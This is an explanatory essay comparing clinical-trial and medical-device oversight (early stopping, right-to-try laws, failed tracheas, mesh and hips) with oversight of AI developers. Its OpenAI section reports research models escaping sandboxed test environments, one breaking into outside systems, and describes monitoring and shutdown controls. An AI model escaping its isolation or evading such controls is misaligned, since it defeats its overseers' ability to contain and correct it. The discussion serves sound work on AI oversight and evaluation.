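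On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. If the completed trials showed a treatment cutting deaths by 20 per cent (a relative risk of 0.8), the stopped trials would typically show a cut of about 43 per cent (0.8 × 0.71 ≈ 0.57). The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

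Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected in letters to *JAMA* that the comparison was unfair. If many identical trials test a drug that cuts deaths by 20 per cent, those that show a larger benefit early by chance will stop, and the rest will continue. The average benefit in the trials that continue will then be below 20 per cent. Comparing the two sets therefore exaggerates the bias from stopping early, and reviewers who discarded the stopped trials would underestimate the drug. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had found, in calculations published in 2009, that stopping early usually exaggerates a treatment's effect only slightly if the trial has collected at least half its planned data.

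The critics are right that 0.71 is not a good measure of how much a single trial that was stopped early overstates the benefit, and that a review of all the evidence should include such trials. But a doctor deciding whether to use a new treatment often has only the stopped trial, and should expect the treatment's real benefit to be smaller than reported, especially if few patients had died.

Stopping early also leaves less evidence about safety. In the example, if the trial stopped at the third look, 300 patients would have received the new treatment instead of 500. If none had suffered liver failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its risk at 1 per cent rather than 0.6 per cent. The FDA therefore advises committees to consider side effects, how long the benefit lasts and results in important groups of patients before they recommend stopping for benefit.

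### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

An AI developer also sees results continually and can be misled by looking too often. If an unsafe model has a one in twenty chance of passing a safety test by luck, and the team runs a fresh test after each minor adjustment, the model's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 23 per cent. The remedy, as in medicine, is to decide beforehand how many attempts count and what result will stop the work.

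OpenAI has stopped work over safety at least twice. In July 2026 one of its research models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest model for two weeks. This was its first such pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk.

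OpenAI had defined that threshold in advance in its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards for a model that reaches it, even during development. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the time of the pause. It may have had good reason, since most of the document dated from 2023. In a drug trial, though, a sponsor that changed its stopping rules after seeing the results would badly damage the trial's credibility, and the FDA expects sponsors to discuss unplanned changes with it first.

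On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused for a second time, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

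OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no off switch. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. This resembles the rule that a single serious reaction can halt a first-in-human trial. Such a rule suits an event with an obvious cause, but it would not detect a chatbot that slightly worsened its users' depression, because some users would become more depressed anyway. To detect that effect, the developer would need a comparison group, as the CAST researchers did.

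OpenAI divides responsibility in a way that looks similar to medicine. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But the advisers are leaders of the company, who would not qualify for a data monitoring committee because they have a stake in the result.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, comes closer to being independent. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models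 were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. A monitoring committee given only the sponsor's summary would be in a similar position. It could criticise the argument but could not look for harm the sponsor had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

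METR had more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, saying that the details could help competitors. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted. Data monitoring committees also keep results secret, but the FDA can ask for their records when the trial ends.

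The assessment also showed how much room for disagreement a loosely worded threshold can leave. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A *z* of 2.58 indisputably exceeds 2.28, but people can disagree about whether AI has accelerated research enough to count as a warning, and the company making that judgement also benefits from continuing.

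Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and, by METR's own account, some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The lack of secure authority is a weaker objection than it seems, since a data monitoring committee cannot order a sponsor to stop either. But the committee sees results that the sponsor does not, and a regulator with legal powers can follow up its warnings, whereas METR depends on Anthropic for the evidence and for permission to publish much of it.

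Developers could not copy the medical arrangement completely, because they need to see test results to train a model. They could come closer after release. When a company gives a new version to some users while others keep the old one, it could send reports of harm, separated by version, to an outside group. The number of reviews and the threshold for withdrawal would be fixed before the first user receives the new version.

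## Giving access before the evidence is in: expanded access and right-to-try laws

Some patients will die before a trial of the drug they want finishes, and many cannot join it because they are too ill or live too far away. American law gives them two routes to an unapproved drug. Under expanded access, also called compassionate use, the FDA permits the treatment, usually for one patient at a time. Under the federal Right to Try Act of 2017, which became law in May 2018, the patient, the doctor and the drug company can go ahead without asking the FDA.

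### The two routes side by side

The table combines the text of the Act with the FDA's criteria for expanded access, some of which the law firm AGG summarises in *Let It Grow*.

| | Expanded access | Federal right to try |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Has a serious or life-threatening condition, no comparable treatment and no way of joining a trial | Has a life-threatening condition, has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug |
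| Drug | Any investigational drug, if the FDA finds that the possible benefit justifies the risk | Has completed phase 1, has no approved use and is still in active development |
| Who must agree | Patient, doctor, company, FDA and an ethics committee (for a single patient, one member can act for it) | Patient, doctor and company |
| Reports to the FDA | Serious unexpected reactions within 15 days, and a summary when a single patient's treatment ends | Once a year: doses, patients, uses and known serious adverse events |
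| Who can be sued | Anyone involved, under ordinary state law | Doctors and others only for serious misconduct; companies apparently not at all |

Neither route requires a company to supply the drug. A company that supplies it to a single patient may charge only its direct costs.

The Act's liability clause protects companies more than doctors. A manufacturer that complies with the Act has no liability. Doctors, pharmacists and others are also protected, except in cases of reckless or wilful misconduct, gross negligence or an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong, such as assault). The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* applies these exceptions to doctors and others but not to manufacturers. If that is correct, a patient could not sue a manufacturer even for reckless conduct. Some state laws are stricter. For example, the Arkansas Code's *§ 20-15-2110. Immunity*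 (2018) lets patients sue manufacturers for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

The federal Act also protects anyone who refuses to provide a drug. Its immunity goes further than the protection in Lord Saatchi's Medical Innovation Bill, which would have left doctors liable for carrying out a treatment carelessly.

### Abigail Alliance: is there a constitutional right to try?

Campaigners had earlier sought this freedom in court. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001 after failing to get experimental drugs. She had wanted Erbitux, which the FDA approved for head and neck cancer in 2006, according to the Cato Institute (2007). Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA in 2003, arguing that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left have a constitutional right to seek drugs that have passed phase 1.

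In 2006, a divided panel of three D.C. Circuit judges agreed that terminally ill patients with no approved alternatives had a constitutional right to seek experimental drugs that had passed initial safety trials. The full court overturned that decision by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007). American courts give special protection to a right the Constitution does not mention only if it is "deeply rooted" in the nation's history and tradition. The government needs a compelling reason to restrict such a right, but only a rational reason to restrict any other claimed freedom.

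The Alliance argued that until 1962 the government had left doctors and patients to judge whether a drug worked. Judge Griffith, writing for the majority, answered that American governments had regulated drug safety for much longer. Virginia restricted the dispensing of drugs in 1736, and since 1938 companies have had to prove that a drug is safe before selling it. A drug that has only passed phase 1 does not meet that standard. He cited encainide and flecainide, the heart drugs in CAST, as examples of drugs whose dangers appeared only in larger trials. He added that a lack of past regulation does not create a right, since otherwise drivers could object to speed limits.

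The Alliance also relied on three older legal doctrines, and the court rejected each comparison:

- Necessity can excuse breaking the law to avoid a greater evil, but not when the legislature has already weighed the two, as Congress had.
- Someone who blocks a rescue can be liable if the help was necessary, but nobody can know that an unproven drug is necessary.
- Self-defence allows reasonable force against an attacker, and taking a possibly unsafe drug with no proven effect is not comparable.

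Patients may refuse life-saving treatment, but the court traced that right to an old rule against forcing treatment on people, which does not entitle anyone to obtain a drug. Because the court found no fundamental right to obtain one, the FDA needed only a rational reason for limiting access, and the court accepted protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs as such a reason.

Judge Rogers, dissenting, thought the majority had defined the right too narrowly. She argued that the Alliance was claiming a right to try to save one's own life, and that the limits on self-defence and necessity show only that the government can sometimes override this right. She was correct that a right can exist and still have limits. But her approach would have required judges to decide how much evidence a dying patient's drug needs, and they are poorly placed to do so. The majority left that decision to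 Congress and the FDA, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2008. In 2018, Congress gave campaigners much of what they had wanted.

### Was the regulator the obstacle?

The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* gives the number of applications to treat individual patients with unapproved drugs and biological products. The table combines emergency and non-emergency applications but leaves out a much smaller number that doctors made under existing trial permissions.

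| Year to September | Applications | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 1,743 | 98.1% |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 9,201 | 99.6% |
| 2021 | 2,261 | 2,248 | 99.4% |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 2,353 | 98.2% |
| 2023 | 2,288 | 2,261 | 98.8% |

The 2020 total includes 6,292 emergency applications for biological products, probably mostly for plasma from people who had recovered from Covid-19.

Companies have used the right-to-try route far less. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four in 2023 and five in 2024. Companies must also tell the FDA how many patients they treated, but the law does not require the agency to publish that figure. President Trump has said that the Act saved thousands of lives, but FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and received none (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026).

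The FDA rarely refuses an application, and it usually decides quickly. Between 2010 and 2015, it typically allowed emergency requests immediately by telephone and decided the others in a median of four days. But the approval rate does not show how many patients wanted a drug and did not get it. A doctor normally needs the company's agreement before applying, so the figures leave out patients whom a company turns down. In Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access INDs*, critics argue that other barriers also keep vast numbers of patients from applying.

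The right-to-try law let companies bypass the FDA, but it did not lead to many more patients receiving drugs. This is rough evidence that the FDA was not the main barrier to access. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to say no. They may have little of the drug to spare, and they can't profit from supplying it.

The FDA may still influence those refusals, because a company might fear that a death outside its trial would harm its application for approval. Congress tried to remove this fear in the Act by barring the agency from holding right-to-try results against a drug unless they are critical to judging its safety, and the FDA reports no case of using them. Large companies still avoid the route. The ethicist Alison Bateman-House told FactCheck.org that a company seeking the FDA's approval for a drug has no reason to avoid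 the agency when giving out that drug early.

She also described a benefit of FDA review that approval rates do not measure. The agency sees confidential results from a drug's trials and other uses, so it can require changes to a treatment plan before allowing it. A doctor who bypasses the agency may never learn of a danger that has appeared elsewhere.

### The case for wider access and the case against

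The strongest argument for wider access is that dying patients should be able to decide which risks to take with their own lives. Reason's *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (2026) applies this argument to people with an inherited brain disease that no approved drug slows. Patients may also die before testing ends. The Alliance put the average period of testing at nearly seven years, and a patient who dies during that time gains nothing if the drug is later shown to work.

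Abigail Burroughs is a powerful example because the FDA eventually approved Erbitux. But the appeals court cited an estimate that only 5 per cent of cancer drugs entering trials win approval, and few people remember the patients who wanted the others. The Alpena News' *The FDA should grant Americans the right to try new cancer treatments* (2026) describes a 19-year-old American who regularly flies to London for a treatment that her doctors credit with clearing a brain tumour. Her recovery is a good reason to study the treatment, but it does not show how many patients had the same treatment and died.

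Opponents say the laws give patients false hope. Supporters can fairly reply that a patient who understands the odds may reasonably accept them, but research on therapeutic misconception suggests that many patients will not understand them. A patient may also spend their last weeks ill from side effects or far from home.

Wider access could also draw patients away from trials, as critics of Saatchi's Bill feared. In the 1990s tens of thousands of American women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants. Most had it outside trials, which struggled to recruit. The main results appeared only from 1999 onwards and showed no clear gain in survival over standard treatment. Both federal routes limit this danger by accepting only patients who cannot join a trial. FDA officials have said that results from expanded access can support a drug's approval, according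 to Citeline's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says*. These results are most useful for revealing side effects. As doctors found with pentosan, results without a comparison group can rarely show that a drug lengthened anyone's life.

The routes differ most clearly in follow-up. If a right-to-try drug injures a patient in January, the company may not have to tell the FDA until the following year, and other patients may have taken it by then. Expanded access already gives most dying patients a decision within days, so although they have good reason to want faster access, they gain little by giving up the FDA's advice, prompt reporting and the right to sue.

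### Montana and bespoke treatments

Montana has gone much further than the federal Act. In 2023 it stopped requiring patients to be terminally ill. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) created licensed "experimental treatment centers", which can offer drugs and devices that have completed phase 1, even if no American trial is ongoing, provided a qualified institution has documented their safety. Patients need only have evaluated the approved alternatives. The centres can set their own prices, but must spend 2 per cent of profits on free treatment or insurance for Montana residents. The bill passed its final House vote by a single vote, according to The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025).

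SB 535 also weakened the consent requirements. Doctors previously had to warn patients that new, unanticipated or worse symptoms might result. The law removed that requirement, although doctors must still describe the best, worst and most likely outcomes. The warning about unanticipated effects was perhaps the most important one for a treatment that may have had only a phase 1 trial.

The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) restored some protection through rules that took effect on 25 July 2026. A review board of at least five people, including a doctor, an ethicist and a researcher, must approve each treatment. Centres must report serious adverse events to the state within five days, and the board must publish a summary of results every year. These duties are stricter than the reporting rules in the federal Act. However, each centre chooses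 its own board, and patients must sign an agreement containing the state's "Immunity From Suit" provision.

The first drug received approval under this system by early September, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). Niklas Anzinger, an investor whose community in Honduras houses a gene therapy clinic, expected at least ten submissions over the following year. Federal law still applies in Montana, so a company may break it by shipping an unapproved drug there for a patient who does not qualify under the federal Act.

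Other states have changed their laws for treatments designed for a single patient. Such a treatment can't meet the federal requirement of a completed phase 1 trial, because no other patient can take it. Arizona passed the first law on individualised treatments in 2022, and several states have followed. These laws generally cover treatments based on a patient's own genes, for life-threatening or severely debilitating illness.

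Expanded access can also work for these patients. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, who had a rare genetic disease that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. They designed a gene-editing drug for his mutation in about six months, and the FDA allowed them to use it a week after they applied. He started on a very low dose. After further doses he could eat more protein and needed less of his other medicine, although his doctors could not yet say how long the benefit would last.

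In November 2025 the FDA's leaders announced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for bespoke therapies, and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. A developer has to identify the biological cause of the disease, show that the therapy corrects it, and show that patients do better than expected from the disease's usual course. Success in several consecutive patients can then support approval, even if each received a slightly different version, and the developer must keep looking for harm after approval. This approach suits diseases that follow a predictable course without treatment better than those in which survival varies widely, such as vCJD.

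### Early access in Britain

Britain has no right-to-try law, but patients can get unlicensed drugs in two main ways. One is the Early Access to Medicines Scheme, which began in 2014 and covers drugs for life-threatening or seriously debilitating conditions that lack adequate treatment. The medicines regulator first decides whether a drug is promising, then examines the trial results and publishes an opinion on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Doctors can use this opinion when deciding whether to prescribe the drug, which the company supplies free until it has a licence. Most drugs in the scheme are well past phase 1, so the scheme shortens the wait for nearly finished drugs but does little for patients who want one at an earlier stage.

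British doctors can also prescribe an unlicensed medicine, known as a "special", when a patient has a special need that no licensed product meets. The regulator licenses British manufacturers of specials and can object to imports, but it does not approve each patient's treatment. The doctor takes direct personal responsibility for prescribing the medicine, and companies may not advertise it.

Like right to try, this leaves the decision largely to the doctor and patient. But a British doctor who prescribes a special has no immunity, so an injured patient can sue and a court will apply the Bolam test. That risk gives doctors a reason to check the evidence and consult colleagues. The American Act weakens this reason by protecting doctors from liability for anything short of gross negligence.

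### The person at risk is the person who asked

Under all these arrangements, the patient or someone acting for them asks for the treatment, and the patient bears most of the physical risk. Someone with an untreatable illness who asks an untested AI system for ideas is in much the same position. In most AI deployment, however, a company or public body decides to introduce the system, and people who never requested it may bear much of the risk.

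## How oversight failed: artificial tracheas, vaginal mesh and metal hips

Patients who seek early access to a drug know that it is unproven. Most people who received vaginal mesh or a metal hip were not told this about their implants, because the products were already on sale and surgeons regarded them as ordinary. Patients who received artificial windpipes in Stockholm knew that the operation was new, but not how little evidence supported it. In all three cases, someone gave a clear warning years before doctors stopped using the treatment.

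### Artificial tracheas

Surgeons can cut out a short length of damaged windpipe (trachea) and join the ends, but a longer gap needs a replacement. In 2008 the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini began to offer one, a dead donor's windpipe stripped of its cells and seeded with the patient's stem cells. *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* reports that he had treated about twenty patients with engineered windpipes by 2015, and that medical journals and the press hailed the first successful engineered organ.

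The version he used at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm from 2011 needed no donor. Staff bathed a plastic tube in the patient's bone marrow cells and added growth factors just before he implanted it. Blood vessels and a living lining were then supposed to grow into the plastic.

There were good reasons to doubt this. In 2009 the surgeon Pierre Delaere and a colleague had pointed out in *The Lancet* that nobody had ever seen so much tissue regenerate without a blood supply, which Macchiarini had not restored in the donor version. The objection applied at least as strongly to the plastic one. Swedish inquiries later found no animal study from before the first operation showing that the plastic windpipe worked. Macchiarini's team published a study in rats in 2014, but it concerned the oesophagus, and the team retracted it after an investigation raised technical problems (Sjöqvist,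 Jungebluth and colleagues, 2017, *Retraction*).

No ethics committee reviewed the operations, because the hospital treated them as last-resort care, which did not need a committee's approval. Sweden's director of public prosecution, Mikael Björk, said in the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the Prosecutor Concerning Verdict in Case with Artificial Tracheas* (2023) that the operations "were research, not care". He was probably right, since Macchiarini repeated the procedure and published the results as a scientific advance. A committee would have asked for results from animal tests, and there were none.

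Three patients received plastic windpipes at the hospital in 2011 and 2012. According to *Tracheal Replacement*, a review of such operations, they were two men with tumours, aged 37 and 30, and a 22-year-old woman injured by earlier medical treatment. She later received a second plastic windpipe. *The Growing Medical Need for Tracheal Replacement* reports that the grafts had no blood vessels or lining and had not joined the surrounding tissue. Holes opened where the plastic met the patient's own windpipe, and scar-like tissue blocked the airway. All three patients died after repeated operations. Macchiarini also operated in Russia. Before surgery, one of his patients there who later died could breathe through a hole in her neck and was not close to death.

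Early results could easily have misled other surgeons. The first Stockholm patient lived about two and a half years after the operation, so he would have counted as a success in a report at six months. *Tracheal Replacement* also describes three patients who received a different synthetic windpipe from another team. All were alive at six months, but nobody had taken tissue samples to check for a working lining.

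Four doctors at the Karolinska compared the patients' records with the published papers and reported Macchiarini in 2014. Hospital managers accused them of breaching patients' privacy by reading the records. In May 2015 an outside investigator found misconduct, but the head of the Karolinska Institute, the medical university where Macchiarini worked, cleared him that August. The institute did not dismiss him until 2016, after a television documentary. Investigations at both the institute and University College London eventually confirmed scientific fraud and unethical behaviour, according to *Challenges With the Development of Biomaterials for Sustainable Tissue Engineering*.

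In its final ruling in 2018, the institute also criticised members of the group that had reported him, because they were co-authors of some of the papers. Co-authors share responsibility for a paper, but the people who can expose a bad study have often worked on it, and they are less likely to speak up if they expect to be punished along with its leader.

Prosecutors dropped the case in 2017 and reopened it in 2018. In June 2022 a district court gave Macchiarini a suspended sentence for causing bodily harm to one patient and acquitted him of the charges involving the other two. Prosecutors appealed, and in June 2023 the Svea Court of Appeal (2023) sentenced him to two and a half years in prison for gross assault on all three. The court found that the two men had not been in an emergency, and that although the woman had been, operating on her in this way was still indefensible. Macchiarini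 denied any crime.

The court convicted the surgeon because he had realised that the operations might injure the patients and had been indifferent to that risk, though it did not doubt that he had hoped his method would work. It also found that the patients could have lived for "a not insignificant amount of time" without surgery, according to Newsday's *Swedish appeals court ups surgeon's sentence for harm during experimental windpipe transplants*. The judge in *Simms* had approved pentosan largely because the patients had very little to lose, but in Stockholm nobody independent checked whether this was true of the surgeon's patients before he operated.

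### Vaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops and presses into the vagina. The traditional repair uses the woman's own tissue, and between 6 and 29 per cent of women need another operation, according to *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery*. Surgeons had long strengthened hernia repairs with synthetic mesh, and many thought of prolapse as a kind of hernia. Slings, narrow strips of mesh that support the urethra to treat incontinence, had also worked well. Manufacturers therefore developed larger pieces of mesh for surgeons to insert through the vagina.

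Little was known about how mesh would behave in the pelvis, and nobody yet knew what properties a good pelvic mesh should have. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that in its 1999 guidance the FDA asked for a mesh's tensile and bursting strength but not for tests of repeated strain.

American law let manufacturers avoid the obvious safeguard, clinical trials. When Congress extended device regulation in 1976, it let companies sell a new device without full testing if the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Under this route, called 510(k) after the section of the law, the company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before the planned launch and names the earlier device, known as the predicate. The company usually supplies laboratory or animal tests rather than results in patients.

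The weakness is that a predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an older device. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced these claims of similarity back through FDA records. They found 61 devices whose clearance ultimately depended on two products. Mersilene was a mesh that surgeons had used for hernias since 1954, and ProteGen was a sling cleared in 1996 that had itself relied on Mersilene. None of the 61 submissions contained clinical trial evidence.

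Similarity to a bad device does not show that a new device is safe. The maker of ProteGen withdrew it in 1999 because of complications, but devices that had cited it could stay on sale. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* warns that an unnoticed design flaw can spread this way from one device to many. Small differences can also add up over several generations, until the newest mesh has little in common with the oldest.

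For the products that Heneghan and colleagues could match to a randomised trial, the first trial appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. Those trials showed that mesh had benefits. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes one trial of 389 women in which treatment was successful after a year for 61 per cent of those given mesh and 35 per cent of those given traditional repair. But the women given mesh had more bleeding and bladder injuries. A wider review in 2016 found that fewer women with mesh needed another prolapse operation, but more needed further surgery once other problems were counted. About 8 per cent of women with mesh needed an operation because it had worked through the vaginal wall.

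The harm came to light mainly through reports of injuries. The FDA cleared the first mesh designed for prolapse in 2001 and warned doctors about complications in October 2008. By 2011 it said serious complications were not rare. In 2012 it issued 119 orders requiring manufacturers to study mesh devices already on sale.

| Manufacturer's response by March 2017 | Orders |
|---|---|
| Stopped selling the device | 79 |
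| Changed its approved use, so the order no longer applied | 26 |
| Began a study | 11 |
| Other | 3 |

The 11 orders led to only seven studies, because some companies combined theirs, and none had reported results. Withdrawing a device protects future patients, but women who already had the mesh lost the chance to learn how often it failed. Many could not simply have it removed, because tissue grows through the mesh. The FDA moved prolapse mesh into its highest risk class in 2016 and in 2019 ordered the last manufacturers to stop selling it.

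By late 2017, more than 100,000 lawsuits over vaginal mesh were under way (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, *Transvaginal mesh failure*, 2017). That year in Britain, NICE proposed that surgeons use mesh for prolapse only in research. A government-commissioned review led by Baroness Cumberlege reported in July 2020 on mesh, hormone pregnancy tests and valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children. It found avoidable harm on a large scale and called for schemes to compensate patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The Hughes Report* (2024).

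The government then asked Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, how to compensate people harmed by mesh and valproate. *The Hughes Report* (2024) recommended a scheme that would not require patients to sue, starting with interim payments of £20,000 for mesh and £100,000 for valproate. In March 2026 the health secretary promised a decision within the current Parliament. Hughes used her legal powers in June to demand details and received a reply on 2 December. The reply contained no decision and no firm timetable, according to her office's *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026). The women still have no compensation scheme more than six years after the Cumberlege review.

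### Metal hips

An artificial hip has a ball that moves in a cup. From the late 1950s most surgeons used a metal ball in a plastic cup, which worked well but tended to fail after 10 to 15 years as particles of worn plastic damaged the bone. Young, active patients could therefore expect several operations. Manufacturers returned to an older design, a metal ball in a metal cup, hoping better engineering would make it last longer.

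DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) in July 2003. One version capped the patient's bone with metal (resurfacing), and another replaced the whole joint. *Living with a recalled implant* estimates that 93,000 people received an ASR.

The replacement version reached American patients by the 510(k) route. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. These devices included metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned. In Europe, manufacturers of hip implants compiled a technical file that an approved private body could inspect, but did not have to run a randomised trial first.

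Several countries had registries that recorded each hip operation and any later replacement, known as a revision. The Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007 and 2008. The British registry did the same in 2009, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. DePuy recalled the ASR worldwide in August 2010.

| Patients | Time since surgery | Hips revised |
|---|---|---|
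| Australian registry, other resurfacings | 5 years | 4% |
| Australian registry, ASR resurfacing | 5 years | 10.9% |
| British registry, ASR | 3 years | 7.5% |
| One Chinese hospital's patients, ASR replacement | 7 years on average | 24.3% |

The Australian figures come from *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* and the British one from *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. The Chinese study, *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019), followed only 74 patients. If the Australian rate had applied to all 93,000 patients, about 10,000 would have needed another operation within five years, about 6,400 more than with other resurfacings.

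No surgeon could have detected the ASR's higher revision rate alone. A surgeon who had implanted 20 ASRs would expect about two revisions in five years, compared with about one for other resurfacings, and could attribute the difference to chance. Among 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are 109 and 40, a difference that registries could detect. But the registries had no power to stop sales, and three years passed between the first Australian report and the worldwide recall.

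In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims over the ASR. British patients who sued over a different DePuy hip, the Pinnacle, did much worse. Its metal-on-metal version went on sale in 2002, and 312 patients claimed that metal debris had damaged the tissue around their hips.

The patients sued DePuy under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Claimants under the Act do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public was entitled to expect when it went on sale. In the High Court's *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), Mrs Justice Andrews rejected the patients' main argument, that a tendency to shed harmful metal debris was itself a defect. She reasoned that all artificial hips shed debris and that some patients react badly to it.

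Their alternative argument was that the Pinnacle was much more likely to fail within ten years than other hips available in 2002. Andrews accepted that this would make it defective but found that they had not proved it. In 2002 surgeons could expect about 15 per cent of comparable metal-on-plastic hips to fail within ten years. The registry's estimate for the Pinnacle was 13.98 per cent, but she thought it too unreliable to use, because alarming press reports had led some patients to notice more pain and cautious surgeons had replaced hips that were working. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018), four of the six patients whose cases the court examined in detail had not had the reaction.

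The evidence supports Andrews's conclusion, but the case shows how little product liability may offer patients when nobody understood the risks at the start. DePuy's own expert agreed that if surgeons had known in 2002 what they knew by 2012, they would have had no reason to use the hip. Andrews replied that a product can perform worse than its rivals without being unsafe. Even if the patients had proved a defect, DePuy could have tried to show that nobody could have discovered it at the time.

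Surgeons changed their practice without that much proof. In 2012 the British Hip Society advised against large metal-on-metal replacements outside approved research, and in 2013 DePuy stopped selling the metal Pinnacle. Weaker evidence was enough, as it is when a trial is stopped for harm, because patients could have another type of hip.

### Would better consent have prevented the harm?

Better consent would have helped women with prolapse most. The condition is distressing but rarely dangerous, and they could have chosen a traditional repair or no surgery. Many would probably have refused mesh if their surgeons had told them it had not been tested in a trial. In a March 2026 letter to the prime minister, which the Patient Safety Commissioner quoted, Hughes blamed the harm partly on "a breakdown in informed consent". But until the trial results came out, even an honest surgeon could not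 have told a woman how the better chance of a successful repair compared with the risk of further surgery.

DePuy, which made the Pinnacle hip, warned surgeons in a 2002 technical guide that the full biological response to metal particles was "currently unknown", but the warning did not reach every patient. In 2007 a surgeon recommended the hip to Ian Haley, a keen golfer aged 61. Mr Haley remembered him saying that "it will last you 20 years". Five years later he needed a second operation, because a large mass had grown around the joint and destroyed muscle. An accurate account might have led him to choose plastic. But his surgeon seems to have believed what he said, as most surgeons did, so correcting the mistake required long-term results from many patients rather than more openness from doctors.

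Consent would have protected the windpipe patients least, because they were seriously ill and a famous surgeon at a famous hospital was offering them hope. They needed someone independent to ask for the animal evidence before the first operation. A long pause after that operation would also have helped, since the second man received his graft about five months later, before anyone could know whether the first graft would last.

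| | Plastic windpipes | Prolapse mesh | ASR hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | 2009, letter in *The Lancet* | 2008, FDA notice | 2007, Australian registry |
| Use or sale stopped | 2013, in Stockholm | 2019, in the United States | 2010, worldwide |
| Time between them | About 4 years | Over 10 years | About 3 years |
| Most useful missing safeguard | Independent review before the first patient | Trials before wide use | Slower spread while registries collected results |

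The ASR hip harmed far more patients than the windpipes, but it had the shortest delay of the three, probably because registry data allowed comparison with other hips. Prolapse mesh had no comparable registry when its use was growing fastest, so for years regulators relied on injury reports. Those reports showed that mesh could cause harm, but not how often, because nobody knew how many women had received it or how many injuries went unreported.

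### The devices that succeeded

Good devices also reached patients under the same loose rules. Heneghan and colleagues include an incontinence sling cleared in 1998 in their ProteGen family tree, but they cite evidence that slings of this general type are safe and effective, although they have badly injured some women. At about the same time as the metal Pinnacle, manufacturers introduced a rival, hip cups made of a tougher plastic, also after laboratory tests that could not show how it would perform in patients. The new plastic wore much more slowly than the old one, and the patients' engineering expert in *Gee* called it a "game changer".

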